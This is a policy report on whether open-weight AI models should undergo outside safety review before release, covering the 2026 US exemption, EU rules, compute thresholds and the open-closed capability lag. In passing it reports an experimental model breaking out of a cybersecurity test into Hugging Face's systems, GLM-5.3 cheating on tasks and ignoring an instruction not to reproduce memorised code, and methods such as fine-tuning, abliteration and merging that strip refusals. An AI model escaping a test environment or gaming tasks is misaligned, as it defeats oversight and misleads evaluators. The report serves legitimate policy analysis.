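# Safety review of open-weight AI models before release, and how states could agree on it through the G20 and other forums

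## Background: open weights, review before release, and the dispute of 2026

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training, for anyone to download. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers and change its behaviour, and the developer cannot recall the copies. In a pre-release review, someone other than the developer assesses a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards before the public gets the model. In 2026 AI companies and governments argued over whether the most powerful open-weight models should be reviewed this way, and what a review in one country could achieve while companies elsewhere keep publishing. Both questions may reach the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, whose leaders meet near Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026 and in Manchester in November 2027.

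### What the weights are, and what people can do with them

A language model is a long calculation. A computer converts the user's text into numbers, combines them with the model's own numbers through a set order of multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The set order of operations is called the architecture, and the model's own numbers are called weights, or parameters. Training means running this calculation on enormous quantities of text, measuring the error in each prediction, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce it. The model learns to translate Finnish or find a flaw in a web server through this process, without a programmer writing in those abilities. Everything it learns is stored in the weights, so anyone who has the weights and the architecture has the working model.

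Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are used in any one step of the calculation, according to Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. At four bits, or half a byte, per weight, the model takes up roughly 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. But running it takes a server with many specialised processors, and Digital Trends expected cloud providers and larger companies to be the first to offer K3 at scale. Other open-weight models are small enough for a personal device, as Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*.

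People often call these models "open source", which Hall describes as an "imprecise but evocative shorthand" in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. Open-source software comes with its source code, so others can read how it works and rebuild it. The nearest equivalent for an AI model would be its training data and training code, which developers of open-weight models usually do not release. Moonshot has not released all of K3's training data or all of its training process. Outsiders can run, probe and change K3, but they cannot retrace how Moonshot made it or check what the training data contained.

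The usual way to change a model is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data. It adjusts the weights in the same way as the original training, but takes less time and costs far less. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its old contracts so that it drafts in the house style. Developers commonly train a model to decline certain requests, but a user who has the weights can train it further on examples in which it complies, until it no longer declines. According to *Beyond the binary*, a report on open-weight models by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, this takes minimal cost and effort. The report adds that fine-tuning for a harmless purpose sometimes weakens the refusals by accident, and that standard evaluations often miss the change.

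### Closed models and their safeguards

A closed model is one that users can reach only through servers run by its developer or a partner. Users send text and get text back, but they never receive the weights. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell their most capable models this way.

A safeguard is any measure that keeps a model from giving dangerous help, and a hosted service can combine several. Trained refusals are part of the model's weights, while the other safeguards operate outside the model, on the server. A filter, often a second, smaller model, can read each request and answer and block some of them. Staff can watch for users who repeatedly ask about nerve agents and close their accounts. The company can also reserve its more capable versions for customers it has vetted, and it can change any of these arrangements overnight when somebody finds a way around them. Someone who downloads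 an open-weight model gets only the trained refusals. A company that hosts an open-weight model can add its own filters, but they apply only to that company's customers.

The operator of a closed model can also switch it off. In June 2026 the Trump administration, citing an unspecified national security concern, barred all non-Americans from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then suspended access for every customer, as WTOP News reported in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). The company could carry out the order because every user depended on centrally controlled servers.

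Safeguards on hosted models also hinder legitimate users. In the summer of 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, the main public site for downloading open models. Hall writes that Hugging Face's investigators first tried commercial American models, which refused to analyse some of the malicious code. The investigators finished the work with a Chinese open-weight model.

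### Who tests a model, and who can stop it

Companies vary widely in how much they test their own models before release. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations found that some developers had robust protocols while others had no structured safety framework. Its later report gives two examples from companies that publish weights. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would test a planned open-weight model against its Preparedness Framework, its internal procedure for assessing risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and then postponed the release on safety grounds. Meta released its Llama 4 models without any public assessment against its own framework. Both companies chose their own tests, judged the results and decided what to do next. Such tests may be very good, but they are not pre-release review as this report uses the term, because nobody outside the company carries them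 out.

In voluntary government testing, a developer agrees to let a public body examine a model before release. The two bodies mentioned most often are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Associated Press uses a newer name for CAISI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Testers can report a dangerous result to the developer and urge it to wait, but the developer may repair the model, delay it or release it anyway.

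A review can stop a release only if a law gives someone the power to block it, for instance by requiring a licence before publication. The current US arrangement, set up by President Trump's executive order of June 2026, is voluntary testing. The order states that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

A law can also make testing compulsory without giving the tester a veto. A developer might have to submit a model and wait for the results, but would still decide whether to publish it. Proposals for "mandatory testing" are often hard to classify for this reason. In July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models in a statement on the company's website, but he did not say there who should decide what happens to a model that does badly.

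### From GPT-2 to the summer of 2026

The argument over publishing weights predates current models. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote passable English prose, but released only a small version, saying that people might use the full one to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. In this staged release, OpenAI alone decided what to publish and when. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications policy, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report that President Biden had ordered the previous October. The report examined marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights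 add to what people can already do with closed models and other existing tools. NTIA judged the evidence too thin to justify restrictions at that time, and advised the government to monitor open models, build up its capacity to evaluate them, and keep the option of acting later.

In 2026 events followed more quickly:

- 2 June: President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which provides for a framework under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before other trusted partners receive them.
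- 17 June: At a working lunch of the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman asked for an international forum to establish "globally accepted standards for testing", according to an Axios article that appears in Ya Libnan's *New global order* (2026).
- 27 July: Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, as Chang (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*.
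- 27 July: Anthropic published Amodei's statement, which opposes a ban on open-weight models and asks for mandatory testing of open and closed ones alike.
- 4 August: White House officials went through the new voluntary framework with AI companies, and it leaves open models out, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).
- 1 and 2 September: G20 ministers met under the US presidency of the group, some three months before the leaders' summit.
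- 30 November: The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that the UK would use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI, for leaders to sign at the summit that the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026) dates to 27 and 28 November 2027.

The two entries for 27 July are part of the same dispute. Shortly before releasing K3's weights, Moonshot had presented the model with its own benchmark results, which put it close to the leading American models. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) that the Trump administration was weighing action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories. White House officials accused Moonshot of training K3 on restricted Nvidia chips and on the outputs of one of Anthropic's models, a practice known as distillation.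 Moonshot had not publicly responded when Digital Trends wrote about the release.

On 24 July a group of technology companies responded to the talk of restrictions with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Nvidia hosts. By 2 August, 235 companies had signed it, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The signatories compare open weights with the open-source software that most of the internet now runs on. They argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few such models creates single points of failure. They also argue that open weights let a broad community of researchers find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards.

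Anthropic did not sign the letter. Amodei wrote that he agreed with much of it, including its points about access, competition and customers' control over their own systems. He rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He said that testing should settle these questions. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to the White House on AI, was among those who accused the company of using safety concerns to defend its business model. Amodei granted that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

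Several measures were under discussion in those weeks, and because they address different things, one can consistently support any of them and reject the others. A ban on American businesses using Chinese models would apply to models because of their origin. Amodei thought it useless against misuse, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Sanctions for distillation or for smuggled chips would punish the way a company built its model, whether or not the model is dangerous. A pre-release review assesses what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold.

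### Why one country's review is not enough to settle the matter

A closed model runs on servers in a country whose government can give their owner orders. Once a model's weights are published, it no longer depends on servers in any one country. Moonshot put K3 on Hugging Face, where a programmer in Nairobi or Manchester can download the same file as one in Beijing, copy it and pass it on. Hedlin notes that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese and that their users are widely spread. According to a Mozilla count cited by Hall, seven of the ten most-used models in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese-built and open-weight.

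So a government that reviews only the models its own companies publish leaves its public exposed to weights that foreign companies release without review. If it holds back a domestic model, people at home and abroad may soon get something similar from elsewhere. Amodei sees this as a reason to widen the review. He wrote that testing "would need to be global" to be effective, with the Chinese Communist Party on board, and he thought limited cooperation was possible because China has its own interest in preventing biological weapons. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts the restrictions themselves for the same reason. He told Hall that once capable models are freely available, holding back American developers is unlikely to keep malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable capabilities.

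Whether it is worth reviewing open models therefore depends partly on which other countries would run their own reviews or accept another country's results. This is a question for a forum that includes both the United States and China, such as the G20, rather than the G7, which does not include China.

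## What publishing the weights changes for a safety review

A review before release assesses a model at one moment, and reviewers in any country can get it wrong. If the model is closed, its developer can correct the mistake afterwards. Publishing the weights removes most ways to correct it, although it also lets far more people look for the mistake.

### What a developer can still do after release

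In 2026 Anthropic revealed that people had used its model Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. If the same people had run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer could not have seen what they were doing or cut off their access.

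| Measure after release | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | The developer can examine requests and answers | Possible only on hosted versions |
| Close accounts | The user loses access | No effect on a user who has a copy |
| Patch the model | Every user gets the new version | Users can keep the old weights |
| Add filters | They apply to every request | They apply only where a host installs them |
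| Withdraw the model | Access ends for everyone | The download page goes, the copies stay |

A model keeps its trained refusals after its weights are published, but they offer little protection. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally declined a task during testing. These refusals were mostly in reverse engineering, which means working out how a finished program operates, and the testers got past them by trying again a few times.

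The same permanence also helps legitimate users. According to AISI, one benefit of open weights is that no provider can change or discontinue a model that someone has built a product on. Anthropic's customers did not have that assurance in June, when the company suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

### Why the review has to be right the first time

People often learn what a model can do only after its release, partly because its abilities depend on more than its weights. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports on tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex by Lyptus Research, which measures AI models' skill at cyberattacks. Lyptus estimated that with a budget of two million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), the model could manage tasks that take a person 3.1 hours. With the same weights and ten million tokens, the estimate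 rose to 10.5 hours.

Hanna Foerster, a computer science doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger comes from the "harness", the software around a model that lets it run code or open files. Programmers keep improving harnesses long after a model comes out. If the model is closed, reviewers can repeat the tests every few months, and the developer can tighten the safeguards if the results get worse. Reviewers of open weights have to judge in advance what the model might do with tools and budgets that nobody has tried yet.

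In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai held back the weights of its open-weight model GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, later tested the released weights in 13 simulated cyberattack scenarios. The model refused none of them and completed three of them at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Z.ai can publish a successor with better protections, but people can keep using the original.

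If a reviewer wrongly holds back a harmless model, businesses, researchers and defenders go without it for a while, but the developer can still publish it later, whereas nobody can reverse the release of a dangerous model's weights. This is a reason to require a wider margin of safety for open weights than for a hosted model with the same test results, though how wide depends on how much harm the skill being tested could do.

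A reviewer examines one set of weights, but other people soon make new models from it. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers altered GLM-5.3 by "abliteration", which means finding the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and editing the weights to suppress it. The researchers could weaken the model's refusals while leaving it able to perform most of its normal tasks.

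Users can also merge models into new ones that no reviewer has tested. Two models fine-tuned from the same original share its architecture, so a user can combine their weights, for instance by averaging each corresponding pair. If one model is unusually good at chemistry and the other no longer refuses requests, the merged model may have both properties. Separate reviews of the two models could miss this.

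Reviewers cannot check every modified copy of a model. Hugging Face already hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in 2025, according to the Centre for Future Generations, and anyone can make another at home without publishing it. Reviewers of the original model can account for these copies only by estimating what others could turn it into.

### What outsiders can find in a published model

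Publishing the weights also makes faults easier to find. Anyone with suitable hardware can examine an open-weight model and repeat someone else's test on the same weights. The developer of a closed model can change it between two tests or turn a researcher away. Foerster told Hall that some companies give special access to people who study defensive security, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires the weights themselves.

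Besides studying GLM-5.3's willingness to attack, Irregular's researchers planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In roughly 80 percent of the successful runs they examined, code that GLM-5.3 had memorised contributed to the answer, so its score reflected prior exposure as well as skill. In another test, they told the model not to reproduce code from memory, and it repeatedly did so anyway. A company about to give GLM-5.3 access to its systems would want to know about these faults. Irregular had also seen closed models rely on memorised code, so outsiders can detect some of these faults through a hosted service too.

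Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, argues in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* that people can fix an open model's vulnerabilities because everyone can see them. The argument works well for faults that harm the model's own users, such as a model cheating on a task, because those users want the corrected version. It works less well for misuse, because someone planning a cyberattack will keep the weights whose refusals fail. Finding the fault warns everyone else but doesn't change the attacker's copy.

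Such warnings can still improve the next review. The US testing body, CAISI, completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai released it and more than a month before the company announced GLM-5.3. A reviewer of GLM-5.3 could have started from the known weaknesses of GLM-5.2. Governments could also use public weights to check one another's findings.

### How far open models trail closed ones

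Open-weight models usually reach a given level of capability some months after closed ones. If this capability lag is long and steady, tests of closed models can show governments what will soon be available for download. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated the lag at four months in May 2026, and AISI, which was measuring something different, estimated it at four to seven months in July.

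From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed models, and eight points behind on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI calculated the lag in months by finding, for each day, the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model.

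"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from resampled data and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If Epoch AI had required a higher score outright, the lag would have been six months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April, scored 151.6, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. Their margins of error overlap so widely that it is debatable whether K2.6 had caught up.

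The index measures general ability, so a dangerous skill could spread faster or more slowly than the average. It also leaves out closed models with too few public results, including some that companies have not released. Epoch AI adds that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more to the public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The true general lag may therefore be well over four months.

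AISI tested only cyber skills, and only two recent open models, both Chinese. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older. AISI also used simulated company networks, in which a model must carry out a long attack by itself. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released a little under seven months earlier, which gives the upper end of the headline range. V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old closed model that was not at the cyber frontier when it was released, so V4-Pro's lag on this test was longer than the headline range.

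AISI cautions that it used few networks, none of which had active defenders, and made no special effort to get the most out of the open models. Its results don't support any conclusion about biology. The lag in months also doesn't account for price. A long run on one of the networks cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

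Other measurements vary with the model, the subject and the date. CAISI (2026) put V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier in general capability. It found GLM-5.2 comparable to a six-month-old closed model overall and to a four-month-old one in cyber skills. Barry applied a cyber version of Epoch AI's index to GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

The most recent figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses a general index by the firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows daily until somebody publishes a better open model.

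It is unclear whether the gap between open and closed models is closing. AISI's estimate of the lag in cyber capabilities fell from the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025, while Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose slightly from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Models with similar benchmark results may also differ in practice. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits (working attacks on a software flaw) in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. But in *php2shell*, a trial by the security company Hacktron, two closed models adapted an existing exploit to a new server within about six hours, while three open models failed, including GLM-5.3 after more than 20 hours. This single task is weak evidence, but it is a reason to be cautious about inferring parity from the benchmark.

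### What a 30-day review adds

Suppose a closed model with a dangerous skill, such as finding exploitable flaws in common software, becomes public in month 0, and an open-weight model with the same skill is ready for publication in month 5. AISI calls the interval preparation time, in which defenders with access to the closed model can act before others get the same ability without the safeguards. If a reviewer holds the open model for 30 days, the preparation time grows from five months to six, or by 20 percent. The same delay would add almost half to K3.1 Pro's lag of 64 days and about an eighth to a lag of eight months. If the reviewer works during the developer's final tests and the release date stays the same, the review adds no preparation time, though it may uncover something that persuades the developer to change the model or wait.

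Defenders can use this time only if they know about the skill. Suppose outsiders take two months after the closed model's release to recognise the skill, but a review during the developer's final tests would have revealed it by release day.

| Models reviewed for 30 days | Defenders learn of the skill | Open weights appear | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Month 2 | Month 5 | 3 months |
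| Open model only | Month 2 | Month 6 | 4 months |
| Closed model only | Month 0 | Month 5 | 5 months |
| Both | Month 0 | Month 6 | 6 months |

On these assumptions, a review gains two months for the closed model and one month for the open model. The gain for the closed model is smaller if outsiders spot the skill sooner or the developer announces it, and zero if the reviewer keeps the finding secret.

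Defenders seem to use such head starts. Anthropic gave 13 large American companies access to Mythos Preview in April, about four months before Z.ai released GLM-5.3. A paper summarised in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* found that these companies then disclosed about 120 percent more software flaws than a comparison group of Chinese technology firms. The gain was about 40 percent when compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms, and some of that may be due to which companies Anthropic chose.

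How much one more month helps depends on how long the repair takes. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. A browser maker could use an extra month to speed up its updates. But Hacktron points out that some organisations leave systems unpatched for months or years. The people who do the repairs may also already be overstretched. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) cites a report that a wave of newly disclosed flaws in October had strained security responders. A month would matter least in biology. Amodei wrote in Anthropic's July statement that defending against a weaponised virus takes several years even in the best case.

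### Whether the lag makes review pointless or sufficient

As these figures suggest, reviewing some open models is pointless because somebody will publish comparable weights within months anyway. Amazon released Ergo, the leading American open-weight model on Raschka's measure, on 1 December with a score of 323. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, had been available for download since 4 November. An American review that delayed Ergo by a month could not have kept that general level of capability from anyone.

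K3.1 Pro was a different case, because delaying it would have delayed the first open-weight model at its level. So the benefit of a review depends largely on whether the model would be the first open one with a particular dangerous skill. Reviewers cannot tell this from overall scores, because a model that is weaker in general may be stronger in one field. The benefit is not much smaller if a closed model already has the skill, because that model's developer can still notice misuse and cut the user off.

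Governments could instead review only closed models and treat each result as a forecast for open ones. AISI has warned, based on closed models, that open models could soon gain cyber capabilities like those of Mythos and GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*. Such warnings are useful, but their timing is unreliable, because the lag can be measured only after the open model has caught up. DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 4.3 months, and nobody could have known that number when o1-preview came out in September 2024.

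Sudden advances make the forecast even harder. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber skills. AISI said the lag it had measured did not predict whether open models would repeat that jump. Four months later, GLM-5.3 nearly equalled Mythos Preview on the exploit benchmark in Anthropic's test. By that measure, a government that had counted on seven months to prepare would have been late.

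An open model could also be the first to acquire a dangerous skill, in which case reviews of closed models would give no warning. According to CBS News, Moonshot claims that Kimi K3 already beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. Reviewers also need to test the open model itself to learn how easily someone could strip its safeguards, because testing a different, closed model can't show this.

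Moonshot offered K3 as a hosted service on 16 July, 11 days before it published the weights, which left a short time to test the model first. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 performed significantly below the newest closed models. The two institutes had this initial result on cyber skills before the weights were published, but hosted access alone could not show them what people would do with K3 once they could modify it.

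## Which models would be reviewed, and whether open ones should be exempt

Moonshot had presented Kimi K3 as close to the leading American models, so the testers knew in advance that it was worth examining. Testers don't know this about most models, and no institute could examine every model on Hugging Face, so a review needs a rule for selecting the few it will cover. The rule can be based on the computation used in training, measured capabilities, distance from the best current models, or the size of the developer. Governments and companies disagree about whether a model that meets the rule should be exempt if its weights are open.

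### Estimating the training computation

Training computation, or compute, is the number of additions and multiplications that processors carry out while a model learns. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and nobody has to test the model. The usual estimate, which Kaplan and colleagues used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters active for each token, and D the number of tokens the model learns from. When the model predicts a token, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, which brings the total to six. The estimate leaves out some smaller costs, and a developer has to add any later stage in which the model practises on problems and learns from its own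 attempts.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Systemic risk means, roughly, that the model could harm public health, safety or society on a large scale. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has 32 billion active parameters and learned from 15.5 trillion tokens:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3 × 10^24

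That is about 30 percent of the EU threshold. A model with 50 billion active parameters and 40 trillion tokens would exceed it:

6 × (50 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25

The formula uses active parameters because many large models consist of blocks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. K2 has about a trillion parameters in total. Using that number in the formula would give 9.3 × 10^25, about 31 times too much, and wrongly place K2 far above the EU threshold. Total counts also distort comparisons between models. EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) lists K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B at 27 billion, about a hundredfold difference. But K3 activates only 104 billion at a time, so if the Qwen model uses all of its parameters, K3 uses only about four times as much compute per token.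 A model with 104 billion active parameters crosses the EU threshold at about 16 trillion training tokens, slightly more than K2 was trained on.

### How a capable model can stay below a compute threshold

Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs, makes it less reliable. Amodei wrote in Anthropic's July statement that distillation takes much less compute than training from scratch and can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. The third row of the table shows a hypothetical case.

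| Training run | Active parameters | Tokens | Operations | Share of EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3 × 10^24 | 30% |
| Larger model | 50 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | 120% |
| Distilled model | 32 billion | 1 trillion | 1.9 × 10^23 | 2% |
| Fine-tuning the larger model | 50 billion | 1 billion | 3 × 10^20 | 0.003% |

According to the recitals of the AI Act, which explain how to read its articles, the total should include the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but this hardly changes the result. Generating text takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so a teacher with 100 billion active parameters could generate the trillion tokens with 2 × 10^23 operations. Including these would bring the distilled model's total to 4 percent of the threshold. For the total to reflect where the model's skill came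 from, regulators would have to count some of the teacher's own training, which may have taken place at another company in another country.

Fine-tuning causes a similar problem after release. Training a model on another billion tokens of examples about breaking into computer networks could change what it is good for, but would take only 1/40,000 of the compute used in its original training. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes responsible for it as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the larger model in the table, that threshold is 4 × 10^24 operations, which is more than was used to train K2.

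Despite these weaknesses, compute is useful as an early warning, because a government can ask every developer planning a training run above 10^25 operations to notify it months before there is a model to test. The government needs other information to identify dangerous models below the threshold and to exempt harmless ones above it from review.

### Going by skill, distance from the frontier, or size of the developer

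A rule based on measured capability would address the danger directly. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya favours this approach in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026). The firm considers the case for controls much stronger once models consistently outdo human experts at attacking computer systems. It adds that regulators usually focus on foreseeable risk and likelihood of harm, so a capability threshold is easier to justify in law than a rule about openness.

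Someone has to test a model to find out whether it needs a full review. One option is to screen models briefly with standard benchmarks, then fully review those that score above a set level. But a developer that does its own screening has little reason to look hard for a skill that would delay its release. The score also depends on the software and computing power available to the model during the test.

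The US framework reportedly selects models by both their skill and their distance from the frontier. According to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), in which China's state news agency, Xinhua, relays American press reports, the framework covers closed American models whose benchmark results show "state-of-the-art" skill in cybersecurity and cyberattack. Xinhua also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that companies and the White House may interpret "state of the art" differently.

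Any such relative standard works badly for open models, because they trail closed ones. Suppose a government reviews a closed model because it is the first that can reliably break into corporate networks. An open model reaches the same skill five months later. By then newer closed models are better, so the open model isn't state of the art and nobody reviews it, although it has the skill that prompted the first review and anyone can download it. A standard based on a fixed level of skill would cover both models. The number of covered models would then grow every year, and the government would need to raise the level whenever defences had caught up.

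Rules based on a developer's size are meant to protect small companies from costs that large ones can easily absorb. California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using over 10^26 operations. A revenue threshold makes sense for paperwork, but the publisher's revenue doesn't affect what a downloaded model can do. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* calls Moonshot a start-up, so a general exemption for start-ups might have exempted K3. Mishcon de Reya understands Amodei's proposal as exempting smaller developers, but his own wording exempts "less capable models, such as those from startups and academia", so a start-up's highly capable model would still be subject to testing.

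### The EU's exemption for open-source models

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets people use, change and redistribute it freely. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B under the widely used Apache 2.0 licence, but Moonshot wrote its own licence for K3, so K3's eligibility for the exemption would depend on the restrictions in that licence.

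The exemption does not apply to a model that poses systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, try to provoke dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. If a model exceeds the threshold of 10^25 operations, its provider can argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

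The reason for this division is that people who have the weights and a description of the architecture can find out for themselves much of what the documentation would tell them. But publishing the weights doesn't make the model less likely to help someone attack a hospital, and it doesn't guarantee that anybody has checked for that risk. The recitals therefore say that an open-source licence is not a sufficient reason to excuse a model with systemic risk. The Act leaves the evaluation to the provider, so it doesn't require an outsider to review the model before release, but it shows how a law can favour open models in general without exempting the most powerful ones.

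### The US exemption of August 2026

At a closed meeting on 4 August, White House officials told AI companies that the new voluntary tests would not cover open-weight models. Staff from Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI took part, according to CNA's *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models*. The Straits Times reported that the exemption includes Chinese models. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) said it applies "at least for now". Xinhua reported that open models could be reviewed later if their capabilities advanced sharply.

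None of these reports, which rely on unnamed sources, gives an official reason for the exemption. The White House had not published the framework and did not answer CNN's request for comment. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) comes closest to an explanation, stating that open models do not yet offer the advanced capabilities of the top American ones, but this is the reporters' description. Remarks by Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, at a conference in Las Vegas are consistent with the exemption but do not explain it. He said that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, and warned that any regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through the process.

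The framework covers only state-of-the-art models, so exempting open models makes a difference only when one reaches the frontier. The argument that open models are weaker therefore does little to explain the exemption. Industrial policy and the difficulty of getting Chinese companies to volunteer are more plausible motives, although no official has confirmed either.

Under the exemption, American companies such as Meta or Nvidia are not expected to submit open models in time for the test results to influence their release. CNN wrote that the framework leaves a fast-growing part of the market unmonitored, which slightly overstates the gap, since CAISI had tested K3 and GLM-5.2 by other means, though it tested GLM-5.2 only after its release. On the day of the meeting, five Democratic senators asked Trump to work with Congress on permanent testing of the most advanced American models. They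 warned against opaque, case-by-case restrictions on these models while Chinese alternatives look cheaper and more predictable.

### The case for exempting open models

The July letter that Nvidia and other technology companies signed is the best-known defence of open weights, and Microsoft counts more than 270 signatories. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they oppose prohibition and "premature restrictions", and want protections that respond to demonstrated harm. They do not ask for an exemption from testing, and they praise openness for allowing rigorous evaluation, so a company could sign the letter and also support pre-release review.

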